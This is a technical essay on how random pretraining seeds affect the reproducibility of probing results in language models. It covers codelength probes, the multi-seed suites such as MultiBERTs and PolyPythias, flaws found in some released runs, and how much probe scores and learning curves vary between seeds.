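# Pretraining seeds and the reproducibility of probing results

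## What a probe measures and what a pretraining seed changes

Probing tests what information a trained neural network carries in its internal activations. A language model turns each word of its input into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which computes new vectors from those below. These vectors are the activations, and nobody assigns them a meaning in advance. To find out whether they distinguish nouns from verbs, for example, a researcher trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict a word's class from its vector, then scores the probe on text not used to train it. The method dates from the mid-2010s and is still standard. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) used a logistic regression on a fixed model's activations to recover which of nine sentences the experimenters had injected into it.

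Most probing studies examine one trained model, but training again with a different random seed produces a different network. A probe's success on the first network does not show that the result would hold on the second.

### From activations to a probe score

Part-of-speech tagging is a good first example because everyone agrees on what the labels mean. In "she can open the can", the first "can" is an auxiliary verb and the second is a noun, so a tagger has to use context. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) ran sentences through ELMo, an early language model with a word-embedding layer (layer 0) and two layers above it. They kept ELMo's weights frozen and trained a probe to predict each word's tag, one of 45, from the activations of layer 1. After training on about 950,000 tagged words, the probe reached 97.5% accuracy on about 57,000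 held-out words.

Belinkov points out in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, that a probe score means little without something to compare it with. A probe on layer 0, which holds each word without its context, already scored 93.7%. In a second experiment on other text, Voita and Titov replaced all the weights above layer 0 with random ones, and the probe scored 95.7%, against 97.8% for the trained network. They also ran Hewitt and Liang's control task, which gives each distinct word an arbitrary tag that a probe can only memorise. At layer 0 the probe scored 96.3% on the arbitrary tags, higher than on the real ones.

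High probe accuracy does not by itself show that pretraining put the property in the activations, a warning that *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) repeats for current models. It also does not show that the model uses the property. The probe is added after training, and *Where's the Plan?* (2026) notes of its own rhyme probes that information can be present in the activations without affecting the output. Retraining the model from many seeds would not remove either limit, but it would show whether the score is typical of the training recipe or specific to one trained model.

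### Codelength

Accuracy counts right answers and ignores how hard the probe had to work for them. Codelength counts both. Imagine two people who both hold the activations, while only one of them holds the labels and wants to send them to the other in as few bits as possible. A trained probe helps, since it makes most labels predictable. But the receiver then needs the probe too, and its cost goes on the bill. In the variational form that Voita and Titov use, the total is

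$$L \;=\; \underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)}_{\text{data cost}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha)}_{\text{probe cost}}$$

where $x_i$ is the activation vector for the $i$-th word, $y_i$ its label, and $p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$ the probability that a probe with weights $\theta$ gives to the correct label. A label with probability one half costs one bit; at probability 0.99 it costs about 0.015 bits. The second term prices the probe. Sender and receiver agree beforehand on a distribution $\alpha$ over possible weights, one that favours weights of zero, and training moves it to a new distribution $\beta$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) gives the number of bits that this move costs. If the activations separate nouns from verbs in some plain way, a small move is enough. Memorising a table of arbitrary tags takes a large one.

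At layer 0, accuracy was higher for the arbitrary tags than for the real ones, but codelength was shorter for the real tags, at 163 kilobits compared with 267. The probe for the real tags also ended up smaller. Both probes started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, and the training method pruned units that contributed too little to justify keeping them. This left 33 and 49 units in the two layers for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the arbitrary tags.

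The online code is a second way to compute the measure, and it does not explicitly count the bits needed to describe the weights. The sender transmits the labels in growing blocks and retrains the probe after each one, so a property that takes many examples to learn requires many bits early on. This method gave 173 and 302 kilobits in the same comparison, close enough to the first method's results to suggest that both measure the same thing. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes these two as the standard methods.

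Codelength has not replaced accuracy or F1 (a score that balances missed labels against false ones), and it shouldn't. A total in bits grows with the size of the dataset, so it is hard to compare across tasks, whereas an accuracy of 97.5% is easy to understand. One remedy is to divide the codelength by the codelength for the same network before any training, as *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) does. The ratio shows how much training has shortened the code.

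Codelength also depends less than accuracy does on the *probe seed*, which sets the probe's initial weights and the order of its training examples. Voita and Titov tried five probe seeds. With one, layer 1 had higher accuracy than layer 2 (97.48% to 97.31%), and with another, layer 2 had higher accuracy (97.48% to 97.38%). Codelength clearly separated the two layers with all five. But every probe used the same ELMo, so these results show that the measurement repeats on that network. They don't show whether a second ELMo would have the same gap between layers.

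### What the pretraining seed fixes

The *pretraining seed* is the number from which the training program derives its random choices during one complete pretraining run. The choices that matter here are the model's initial weights and the order of the training data. The code for BERT, the Google language model used in much of the early probing literature, draws each initial weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.02. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 BERT models that differ only in their initial weights and data order.

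A new pretraining seed can change more than the order of the training data. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained several of the Pythia models, a family of open models for research, with software that shuffles whole documents and then packs them end to end into sequences of 2,049 tokens (words or pieces of words). A new seed therefore changes which texts share a sequence, even though the documents are the same, and van der Wal and colleagues accordingly use the term "batch composition".

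Changing the seed normally changes both the initial weights and the data order, while the corpus, architecture, model size, learning-rate schedule, code and number of training steps stay the same. If two runs differ, we therefore cannot tell whether the weights or the data order caused the difference. Separating these effects requires runs that vary one and hold the other fixed, and van der Wal and colleagues made a few of these at a single model size.

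Changing the seed is about the smallest change that produces a new model. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) describes a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and dataset, and treats seeds of one architecture as the easiest case for any claim that a finding generalizes. If a finding doesn't hold across seeds, there is little reason to expect it in a model with another architecture or corpus.

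### Artifact and procedure

Sellam and colleagues distinguish the *artifact*, one trained model, from the *procedure*, the recipe of architecture, data, initialisation scheme and loss function that could have produced many models. A probing experiment on one model supports claims about that artifact, but it provides only a single sample for claims about the procedure, which concern the whole population of models it could produce.

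The two kinds of claim look alike on the page. Here is one of each, on the same evidence:

- In the released BERT-large model, part-of-speech information is concentrated in earlier layers than coreference information (which words refer to the same thing).
- BERT learns to process language in the order of the classical pipeline, from parts of speech up to coreference.

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) acknowledge that they study one encoder and that others must find out how far the trends hold. They also found the same general ordering in the smaller BERT-base, which is some evidence of generality, though each size is a single run. They conclude that the finding is evidence that deep language models "can represent" syntactic and semantic abstractions. That wording is defensible because "can" needs only one example. More runs are needed to support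 the claim that language models do represent these abstractions, which readers and later citations can easily take from the paper.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, probed 37 checkpoints (saved copies of a model during training) of OLMo-2 1B, an open model, and concluded that moralized representations emerge in stages. The probe for single morally loaded words first reached an average accuracy of 70% at step 1,000. The probe for sentences whose moral sense depends on how the words combine reached it at step 5,000, and the probe for grammatical well-formedness at step 6,000. The 5,000 figure comes from an average over four seeds, but those seeds determine how sentence pairs are split between the probe's training and test sets. All 37 checkpoints come from one pretraining run. Across the four splits, the step ranged from 4,000 to 7,000, and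 on two of them it was later than the grammar probe's 6,000. The order of the last two stages is therefore uncertain even within this one run. A wider gap separates the first stage from the others, but judging whether it is wide enough would require knowing how much these steps vary between pretraining runs, which can't be measured from one run.

Artifact claims are still worthwhile. Someone who plans to monitor one deployed model through its activations needs to know only about that model. Trott considers the objection that all interpretability research is of this kind, and concedes that generalisation would not be a concern if it were. Trott replies that researchers in the field mostly say they are looking for mechanisms that recur across models. I think this is also true of probing papers, at least those with "language models" in the title.

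### Underspecification

Two runs of one training recipe can pass the same tests and still produce models that differ in ways those tests don't measure. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Like a system of equations with more unknowns than equations, such a pipeline has many solutions, and arbitrary details such as the random seed determine which one it returns.

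In their language experiment, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT-large from five seeds, then fine-tuned (trained further on a specific task) each of the five models 20 times to work out which noun a pronoun refers to. All 100 models had a test accuracy between 96.0% and 96.5%. They then measured how much each model relied on gender stereotypes about occupations by correlating its preferences with the share of women in each job. The correlations ran from 0.26 to 0.51, about as wide a range as earlier work had found across different *types* of model (0.31 to 0.55). Test accuracy hardly predicted these correlations (rank correlation 0.08). Models that shared a pretraining seed clustered together, so part of the difference came from pretraining.

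The 100 models relied on the stereotype to different degrees, so the training data alone did not determine how much each model used it. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a measurement of this reliance describes an individual checkpoint, and that general comparisons need several seeds.

These results measure behaviour after fine-tuning, so they do not establish that probe scores vary as much. The same argument still applies to probing, because pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, and the loss has no term for how easily a given property can be extracted at a given layer. A reasonable guess is that probe scores will vary less between seeds for properties that are nearly essential to text prediction, such as part of speech, than for properties that are not.

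### Questions for a single-model result

A reader can put the following to any probing study of one model, most of them with nothing more than its methods section.

- Is the claim about the artifact or the procedure? The title and abstract often differ from the methods on this.
- If the study mentions several seeds, what did they change: the probe, the split of the data, the fine-tuning, or the pretraining itself?
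- What would the same probe score on an untrained copy of the network, or on arbitrary labels?
- Does the claim concern the level of a score, the layer where it peaks, the direction that the probe uses, or the step at which the property appears? One of these may repeat across runs while another does not.
- If the study compares two models, say a small and a large one, is there more than one run of each? With one apiece, the effect of size and the luck of the seed are impossible to tell apart.
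- Could the authors have tried a second run cheaply? *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) repeated its experiments on the public seeds of the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, which is small enough for almost any research group.

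## Choosing models trained from several seeds

Few probing studies can afford to pretrain their own models. Pretraining each of the 25 MultiBERTs took about 4.5 days on 16 of Google's TPU v2 chips. Sellam and colleagues report this as 1,728 TPU-hours (a TPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), or about 43,000 for the whole set. Most researchers who want to test a result on more than one model therefore use a public suite, and the suites differ in what they can be used to test.

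### The public suites

The MultiBERTs are encoders trained to fill in masked words using the text on both sides. The other suites mostly contain models that predict the next token from the text before it. This makes a large difference to a probe. In "she can open the can", BERT's vector for the first "can" may depend on "open", while a left-to-right model's vector depends only on "she can". A part-of-speech result that holds across the MultiBERTs therefore still needs to be tested separately on left-to-right models.

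Stanford's Mistral project (no relation to the company Mistral AI) trained GPT-2, an early left-to-right model from OpenAI, five times at each of two sizes. The PolyPythias add nine runs to the existing one at each of Pythia's five smallest sizes. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) released the Parc models with *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. These models use the same six seeds for three architectures: Pythia's transformer, the state-space model Mamba and the recurrent network RWKV. For each seed, all three architectures train on the same sequences at the same steps.

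DataDecide, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), contains OLMo models trained on different corpora. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used DataDecide's 1B models to compare pairs that share initial weights but not a corpus, and pairs that share a corpus but not initial weights.

| Suite | Model | Parameters | Runs | Checkpoints per run | Data | What differs between runs |
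|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs (2021) | BERT-Base | one size, 12 layers | 25 | final model; 28 more for five runs | Wikipedia and BooksCorpus | weights and data order |
| Mistral (2021) | GPT-2 | 124M, 355M | 5 per size | about 600 | OpenWebText | random seed |
| Madaan and colleagues (2024) | Llama-2 | 7B | 10 | 21, unreleased as of 2025 | 210B tokens | random seed |
| PolyPythias (2025) | Pythia | 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M, 410M | 10 per size | 154 | the Pile, 300B tokens | weights and batch composition |
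| PolyPythias, separate seeds | Pythia | 160M | 3 + 3 | 154 | the Pile | data only (three runs); weights only in name (three runs) |
| Parc (2025) | Pythia, Mamba, RWKV | 130M to 169M | 6 per architecture | 73, over 4,000 steps | OpenWebText | random seed, architecture |
| DataDecide (2025) | OLMo | 1B | at least 2 initialisations | several | several corpora | weights, corpus |

The 7B runs would be the most useful addition, because no other suite in the table goes above 1B, but van der Wal and colleagues reported in 2025 that the checkpoints from those runs were not public. The Pythia family itself goes up to 12B parameters, but has only one run at each size from 1B upwards.

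The number of runs determines how precisely a study can measure seed variation. If scores are roughly normal, an estimate of their standard deviation from $n$ runs has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{2(n-1)}$. The error is 14% with 25 runs, 24% with 10 and 35% with five. The MultiBERTs are clearly the best suite by this measure for studying finished models, but only five of their runs can be followed through training.

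### Steps, tokens and the early phase

A "step" covers a different amount of text in each suite. One step is 256 sequences of up to 512 tokens for a MultiBERT, 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens for Mistral and Parc, and 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens for Pythia. A MultiBERT at step 20,000 (at most 2.6 billion tokens) is at nearly the same point in training as a Parc model at step 4,000 or a Pythia model at step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens each). Plots comparing suites should therefore show training progress in tokens.

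The suites differ most at that point. The MultiBERTs have no trained checkpoint before it, the Parc runs end there, and Pythia has ten trained checkpoints before it, at powers of two from step 1 to step 512.

The gap is serious for the MultiBERTs because Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that probe scores for many properties had settled by step 20,000. Most of the rise came between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and scores for parts of speech and text topic passed 90% of their final values at around step 10,000. In the official checkpoints alone, these properties seem to be present from the start, so it is impossible to tell which of them BERT learned first.

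To fill the gap before step 20,000, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues trained new models from the five published sets of initial weights and saved 29 checkpoints. They continued training to step 40,000 so that they could compare the new runs with the official ones. The original corpus is not public, so they assembled a similar one from open copies of Wikipedia and BookCorpus. The probe scores of the new and official runs followed the same curve where they overlapped.

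The probes' directions matched less well. The subspace angle is 0 degrees when two probes use the same set of directions and 90 degrees when the sets are unrelated. It was around 60 degrees between a new run and the official run with the same initial weights, and above 80 degrees between official runs with different seeds. The extra checkpoints therefore extend a curve of probe scores back to the start of training, but in a study that follows one direction across step 20,000, the change of corpus would look like a change in the model. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues compare directions only within one set of runs.

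This kind of supplement takes little compute. Training to step 40,000 is 2% of a full MultiBERT run, or about 35 TPU-hours at the rate Sellam and colleagues give.

The PolyPythias cover the early phase better, though still thinly. Each run has ten checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 10,000, where van der Wal and colleagues also saw most linguistic information appear. An onset step read from these checkpoints is uncertain by up to 1,000 steps, in addition to any difference between seeds. *pythia-160m-seed42-dense* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) provides a Pythia-160M run with a checkpoint every 50 steps from step 100 to 3,000, then every 200 steps to step 10,000. The run's loss on held-out text differs from that of an official Pythia-160M model by 0.287 at step 1,000, but by no more than 0.056 from step 2,000 onwards. Because it is a single run, it can show the shape of a rise in detail but not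 how much the timing varies between seeds.

### Batch composition

A small example shows what changes when GPT-NeoX, Pythia's training software, shuffles documents before packing them into sequences.

Suppose the corpus has three documents, A, B and C, of 1,500, 1,000 and 1,598 tokens, which fill exactly two sequences of 2,049. In the order A, B, C, the first sequence ends 549 tokens into B, and the model predicts the rest of B without its beginning in context. In the order B, C, A, B stays whole and the cut falls in C. Both models are trained on every token once, but many tokens follow different contexts, and a sequence in one run, such as number 5,000, has no counterpart in another.

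For a typical probing study, this is one more source of seed variation and needs no special treatment. But a study that relates a probe score to the data the model has been trained on so far, for instance by testing whether a word becomes easier to classify after a certain number of occurrences, has to reconstruct that data separately for each seed. According to the model card for *pythia-160m-seed1* from EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, this requires tokenising the Pile with the Pythia tokenizer, downloading the seed's index files, and reading the corpus in the order given by those files with GPT-NeoX.

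### Runs that change only the weights or only the data

Van der Wal and colleagues released six further runs of the 160M model to separate the effect of the initial weights from that of the data. Three "data-seed" runs were meant to keep Pythia-160M's initial weights and change the data, and three "weight-seed" runs were meant to keep the data and change the initial weights. Van der Wal and colleagues still describe the runs this way in their official collection.

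The weight-seed runs do not train from different initial weights, despite their name. Tang and colleagues discovered this while studying how one model can pass a preference to another through unrelated data, which required models with known initial weights. The learning rate in Pythia's first training step is zero, so the checkpoints at step 0 and step 1 should hold identical weights. In the weight-seed runs, the weights at step 0 are new, as intended, but those at step 1 exactly match the weights of Pythia-160M.

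To rule out a mislabelled file, Tang and colleagues checked rows of the embedding table that belong to no real token. These rows get no gradient during training and only shrink, so they keep their initial direction. In the finished models, they still have the same direction as at step 1. All three weight-seed runs therefore started from Pythia-160M's initial weights and followed its data order.

The data-seed runs are sounder because they do share Pythia-160M's initial weights and were trained on the data in a different order. But the order in "data-seed1" does not match the order in the ordinary run "seed1", although it should. Tang and colleagues found this by checking which rare tokens' embeddings had not yet changed at each early checkpoint, which depends on what the model had been trained on by then. If the orders had matched, each pair of runs with the same seed number would have differed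 only in initial weights and could have replaced the failed runs. The mismatch also means that the index files for seeds 1 to 3 cannot be used to determine what the data-seed models were trained on.

So three public runs vary only the data order, and none of the PolyPythias varies only the initial weights. Tang and colleagues trained three replacements. Two have new initial weights and Pythia-160M's data order. The third was trained on a newer version of GPT-NeoX, which turned out to lower the learning rate on a different schedule. In their reproducibility statement, they promise to release the code but don't mention the model weights.

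The failed runs differ from Pythia-160M in little more than one early update, because the optimiser kept a running average that included a gradient from the discarded weights. Yet by the last step, their weights were about as far from Pythia-160M's as the data-seed runs' weights were. Tang and colleagues also retrained Pythia-160M with both seeds unchanged and the original software version, but on eight GPUs instead of 32, which changes how rounding errors add up. Preferences passed between this copy and the original only about as strongly as between models trained on the data in different orders.

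Neither measurement is a probe score, and probe scores may well be less sensitive. But a study that attributes a difference to data order should include at least one rerun with nothing changed, because rounding errors alone could have caused the difference.

Models that share only their initial weights seem to stay closer to each other than models that share only their data order. With hard-label training, a preference passed detectably between models in 47% of attempts when they shared only the initial weights, and in 16% when they shared only the data order. The subspace angles of 60 and 80 degrees in BERT also suggest this. For someone who can train only a few models and wants them to be as different as possible, changing the initial weights is probably more important than changing the data order.

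### Models that only look like sister runs

The original BERT differs from the 25 MultiBERTs in its training recipe as well as its seed. Sellam and colleagues trained the MultiBERTs for two million steps, twice as many as the original, on a newer copy of the corpus. They used sequences of 512 tokens throughout, while the original used 128 for the first 90% of training. After fine-tuning, the original scores below all 25 MultiBERTs on a question-answering benchmark (SQuAD) and above all 25 on a test of whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP). If a probe result from the original BERT falls outside the range of the MultiBERTs, the recipe may be the reason rather than the seed.

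The two smallest PolyPythias have a similar problem. Seeds 1 to 9 were trained on the standard Pile. The original 14M model, which serves as the tenth run (called "seed 0" or "seed 1234"), was trained on a deduplicated version, according to the model card for EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M-deduped*. The official collection lists the original 31M model as deduplicated too.

Pythia Paths, an unofficial note on the suite, traces the published seed-0 evaluations at both sizes to these deduplicated models. It also reports that models trained on the standard Pile took over the old names in February 2026, but the EleutherAI card still says there is no standard 14M version. Until that is settled, the safe choice at 14M and 31M is to use only seeds 1 to 9. The three larger sizes are not affected.

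In the Mistral suite, Michaelov and colleagues used four of the five runs at each size. The medium-sized run with seed 21 has a known problem with its checkpoints, and they also found an anomalous checkpoint at step 256,000 of the medium run with seed 49. They ran every Pythia model in 32-bit precision because of a known issue with the 16-bit format used in training. A probing study should do the same when extracting activations, or at least use the same precision for all seeds.

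Most of these faults are easy to find. For example, comparing the step 0 and step 1 checkpoints, within each run and across runs, takes minutes and would have exposed the weight-seed error.

### Matching the suite to the question

The MultiBERTs are the obvious choice for testing a published claim about BERT, and all 25 finished models are worth using. The complete release is only about 68 GB, including intermediate checkpoints. Testing a claim about when BERT learns something requires the five runs with intermediate checkpoints and the early supplement.

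The PolyPythias are the best suited to questions about model size because they are the only suite here with ten runs at more than two sizes. However, depth and learning rate also change across the series. The 14M, 31M and 70M models all have six layers and differ in width, while the 160M model has 12 layers and the 410M model has 24. The learning rate falls from 0.001 at the three smallest sizes to 0.0003 at the largest. The series also stops at 410M, so a trend across it is weak evidence about a model a hundred times larger.

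The PolyPythias are also the best choice for learning curves in left-to-right models, but a complete analysis requires a lot of storage. The file for one checkpoint of EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-data-seed3* is 375 MB. At that size, all 154 checkpoints of one 160M run would fill about 58 GB, and ten runs would fill about 580 GB. Choosing a subset of checkpoints in advance and keeping every seed makes more sense than dropping seeds to keep every checkpoint. Trott analysed attention patterns on a laptop using nine seeds at four sizes with 16 checkpoints each, 576 models in all.

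Parc suits the narrower question of whether a property that appears in the first two billion tokens also appears that early in other architectures. It cannot show what those architectures encode once they are fully trained. DataDecide is the natural starting point for studying the effect of the corpus, and its 1B-parameter models are also larger than any PolyPythia. Tang and colleagues classify DataDecide's models by initial weights and corpus, not by data order, so anyone trying to isolate the effect of the weights should first check whether the seed also reorders the data.

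Mistral is now mainly useful for checking results from other models. The ten PolyPythias runs share a single recipe, so a result from the 160M and 410M models is stronger if it also appears in Mistral's GPT-2 models of similar size, which another group trained on a different corpus.

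## How much probe scores and learning curves vary between seeds

The most direct evidence comes from van der Wal and colleagues, who probed all five sizes of their PolyPythias throughout training. Their seven tasks involve labeling each token by part of speech (51 classes), grammatical relation, coreference, named-entity type (18 classes), semantic tag (69 classes), sentiment, and document topic (20 classes).

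### The PolyPythias probing experiment

The probe is linear, and its input is a weighted sum of the activations from all layers:

$$\mathbf h(x)=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\alpha_l\,\mathbf h_l(x)$$

Here $\mathbf h_l(x)$ is the vector for token $x$ at layer $l$. The probe learns the layer weights $\alpha_l$ along with its own weights, using the variational codelength as its training loss. Because it learns the layer weights separately for each model, the score does not depend on which layer encodes a property most clearly. If part of speech were clearest in layer 3 of one run and layer 6 of another, the probe could score equally well on both.

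Van der Wal and colleagues report three measures. Macro-F1 averages F1 over all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The codelength ratio is relative to the untrained model, and lower is better. The third measure is the subspace angle between the probes for consecutive checkpoints of one run.

Macro-F1 starts to rise near step 1,000, climbs steeply until about step 10,000 and then stays roughly level on most tasks, except in the smallest models. The codelength ratio improves over the same steps. Both measures follow similar curves across seeds and model sizes, much as Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found with the same method in five MultiBERTs.

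Larger models reach higher final F1 scores. Their final codelength ratios are close to those of the small models for parts of speech, grammatical relations and coreference, but on tasks such as named entities and sentiment, the models above 100M parameters end 5 to 10 percentage points lower.

The subspace angle rises until step 1,000, holds until step 10,000 and then falls to around 20 degrees. Some of this pattern comes from the set-up, because each comparison up to step 512 spans twice as many steps as the one before, and the later fall roughly follows the learning rate. The angle compares each run only with the same run slightly later, so 20 degrees does not mean that two seeds use similar directions.

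The paper shows the spread between seeds as a shaded band around each curve, without a table of values. Anyone who needs the standard deviation for, say, named entities at step 5,000 has to measure it again.

### What a correlation of 0.99 leaves open

Van der Wal and colleagues do put a number on the similarity between sizes. For each seed, they joined a measure's values for all tasks and checkpoints into one long list per size, correlated the lists for different sizes, and averaged the results over pairs of sizes and then over seeds. The average correlation was 0.99 for macro-F1, 0.98 for the codelength ratio and 0.94 for the subspace angle. (The formula as printed also pairs each size with itself. Those pairs correlate perfectly and would have pushed the average to 1, so the actual calculation presumably left them out.)

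These correlations compare model sizes within a seed, so they do not estimate variance between seeds. They also do not show that small and large models score equally, because the correlation would still be 1 if a small model scored exactly half as much as a large one everywhere.

The lists are also bound to have a lot in common. Every curve starts low and rises over the same steps, and some tasks are harder than others at every size. Suppose this shared part has a standard deviation of 30 F1 points, and each size adds independent deviations with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Then

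$$r=\frac{30^2}{30^2+\sigma^2}$$

and $r$ is 0.99 when $\sigma$ is 3. Two sizes would then typically differ by about 4 points on a given task at a given checkpoint. The figure of 30 is a guess, but 4 points is a lot in a field where people interpret much smaller gaps: the two ELMo layers that Voita and Titov compared differed by less than 0.2 points of accuracy. The reported p-values, all below 0.001, don't help much, because neighbouring checkpoints of one run are not independent observations.

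The correlations support the broader claim that models from 14M to 410M parameters learn these properties over the same stretch of training and that roughly the same tasks are hard for them. For a claim about one task at one checkpoint, the relevant measure is the spread between seeds at that point.

In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained five models of GPT-2's smallest size and tracked surprisal, the negative log probability of the correct token, for a million tokens in context during training. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to its curve in another run than to 99.93% of other tokens' curves.

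Some features of a curve repeated better than others. Between runs, the final surprisal correlated at 0.98, the step at which the model had learned the token at 0.84, the amount of later forgetting at 0.79, and the size of late fluctuations at 0.65. These correlations also depend on how widely tokens differ in each feature, so the ranking is only suggestive. Still, it is a reason to expect the timing of a rise to repeat less well than its final level.

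### Stable averages, different answers

Two runs can have the same accuracy and get different questions right. To measure this, van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's multiple-choice answers with those of seed 0, using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two runs give the same answer and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. On two sets of science questions, ARC (Easy) and SciQ, kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by around step 10,000 and stayed there. The timing of the fall is approximate, as they evaluated no checkpoint between steps 3,000 and 13,000.

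With four options and chance agreement of 25%, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to about 62 questions in 100. If both runs have an accuracy of 60%, they might both be right on 45 questions and both wrong on 25, with only one right on the other 30. The two runs would then produce rather different lists of the questions the model can answer.

The early peak is not a sign of reliability, because accuracy at step 1,000 barely differs from chance. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models start with the same wrong default answer. They also compared each run with its own final checkpoint and found a kappa of about 0.5 from step 1,000 to step 10,000. A run at step 10,000 therefore agrees with its final checkpoint about as well as two finished runs agree with each other.

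At 14M and 31M, kappa also reflects the different corpus of seed 0. Comparing all 36 pairs among seeds 1 to 9 would avoid this.

Van der Wal and colleagues did not calculate kappa for their probes, but doing so on the same test tokens would take little extra work. It would need a baseline from two probes trained on one model with different seeds, since their predictions will also differ on some tokens.

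In larger models too, average scores vary little between seeds, while some individual results vary more. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether it helps to train a 3B-parameter model on an artificial bracket language before ordinary text. Over three seeds, the average benchmark score without this extra phase was 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, and the gain from adding it was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. From a single seed, one could have concluded that the extra phase slightly harms grammar or slightly helps it.

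Learning curves from different seeds can have the same shape but quite different values. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tracked nine PolyPythias runs at 160M on a two-way choice between names. All nine dipped below chance early in training, but accuracy at the lowest point was 14.7% in one run and 36.3% in another. Three of the nine were the faulty "weight-seed" runs, which are close to reruns of Pythia-160M, so most of the evidence that the dip is general comes from the other six.

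### When seeds converge, and which checkpoint to probe

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how similar the predictions of different PolyPythias runs are at each stage of training. For a context $s_{<t}$, the text before token $t$, they define convergence as

$$\mathrm{conv}(s_{<t})=\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\theta'}\Big[-\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid s_{<t})\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid s_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

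where $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are two runs with different seeds and $p_\theta$ is a run's distribution over the next token. The value is 0 if the runs predict exactly the same thing and negative otherwise. They preferred this to a correlation for a reason that also applies to the cross-size figures above: two models can correlate almost perfectly while one of them is far more confident than the other.

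Convergence, averaged over 4,662 tokens of held-out text, went through four phases. The last column of the table gives the probe scores from van der Wal and colleagues.

| Steps | Tokens | Predictions of different seeds | Probe scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | up to 34M | close to uniform, hardly changing | at starting level |
| 16 to 256 | 34M to 0.5B | converge sharply on plain word frequencies | at starting level |
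| 256 to 2,000 | 0.5B to 4.2B | diverge sharply as models start to use context | begin to rise near step 1,000 |
| from 2,000 | from 4.2B | slowly converge again in larger models, hardly at all in the smallest | rise until about step 10,000, then mostly level |

The loss falls throughout, so the runs get better at predicting text in the third phase even as they become less similar. Probe scores begin to rise in every seed during the same phase. Predictions can evidently diverge while the same linguistic properties become easier to extract, and Fehlauer and colleagues' results do not measure probe scores.

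The runs converge on similar predictions for frequent words and function words such as "the", but their predictions for rare words end up further apart than they were before training. Probe scores for named entities or topics, which depend mostly on content words, might therefore vary more between seeds than scores for grammatical categories. A probing study could check this by scoring function words and content words separately.

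The phases suggest that a stability test at step 256 or 512 is nearly useless. The runs are alike at that point because they have all learned word frequencies and little else. From step 1,000 to step 10,000, small differences in timing can look like large differences in what the models encode. If F1 climbs steadily by 40 points between steps 1,000 and 5,000, a run that lags by 500 steps will be 5 points behind, even if both runs end at the same score. Comparing whole curves is safer in this range than comparing scores at one step.

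The last checkpoint is the obvious choice for claims about finished models. An earlier one is worth adding for the 14M and 31M models, where scores can change late in training and further training hardly brings the seeds closer together. The exact phase boundaries may be specific to Pythia, whose learning rate rises until step 1,430. Fehlauer and colleagues also found the last two phases in the MultiBERTs, but those checkpoints start too late to show the first two.

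Extra checkpoints from one run cannot replace extra seeds. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, estimated the divergence between Pythia models from the probabilities they give to 10,000 texts. Late in training, checkpoints 1,000 steps apart differed by 0.01 to 0.05 bits per byte, while finished 410M models with different seeds differed by about 0.1. Using ten late checkpoints instead of different seeds would therefore make a result look more stable than it is. Finished models of different sizes differed by between 0.15 (1B and 1.4B) and 1.7 (410M and 6.9B), so the smallest difference between sizes was not much larger than the difference between seeds.

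### Two runs that went wrong

Two of the ten 410M runs, seeds 3 and 4, are outliers. Van der Wal and colleagues took final accuracy on four benchmarks where every model beats chance, standardised it across the seeds of each size, and found that only these two runs were more than two standard deviations from the mean. These were also the only runs in which the researchers saw loss spikes, sudden jumps in a training loss that otherwise declines.

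The loss spikes are better evidence of failure than the two-standard-deviation rule. Fifty runs on four benchmarks give 200 scores, and if they were all normally distributed, about five would fall outside the limits by chance. The rule can also miss real failures, because bad runs inflate the standard deviation used to judge them. If two runs out of ten fail equally badly, neither can be more than two standard deviations from the mean, however bad they are.

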